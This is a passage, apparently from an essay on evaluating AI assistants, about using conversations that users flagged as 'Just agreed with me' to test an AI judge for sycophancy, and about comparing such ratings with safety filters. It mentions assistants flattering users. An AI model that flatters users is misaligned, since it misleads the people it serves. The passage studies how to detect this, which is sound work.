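The preset would still be useful for testing the judge. Conversations that users marked "Just agreed with me" would give the developer real examples, including subtle ones that its staff might not have invented. If Claude rated most of them fine, either the users had misunderstood the label or the question needed rewriting. Tamkin and colleagues similarly compared Clio's ratings with those of Anthropic's safety filters and looked at the groups where the two disagreed.

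Users who gave a thumbs-up to conversations in which the judge found heavy flattery would be good candidates for a delayed follow-up.
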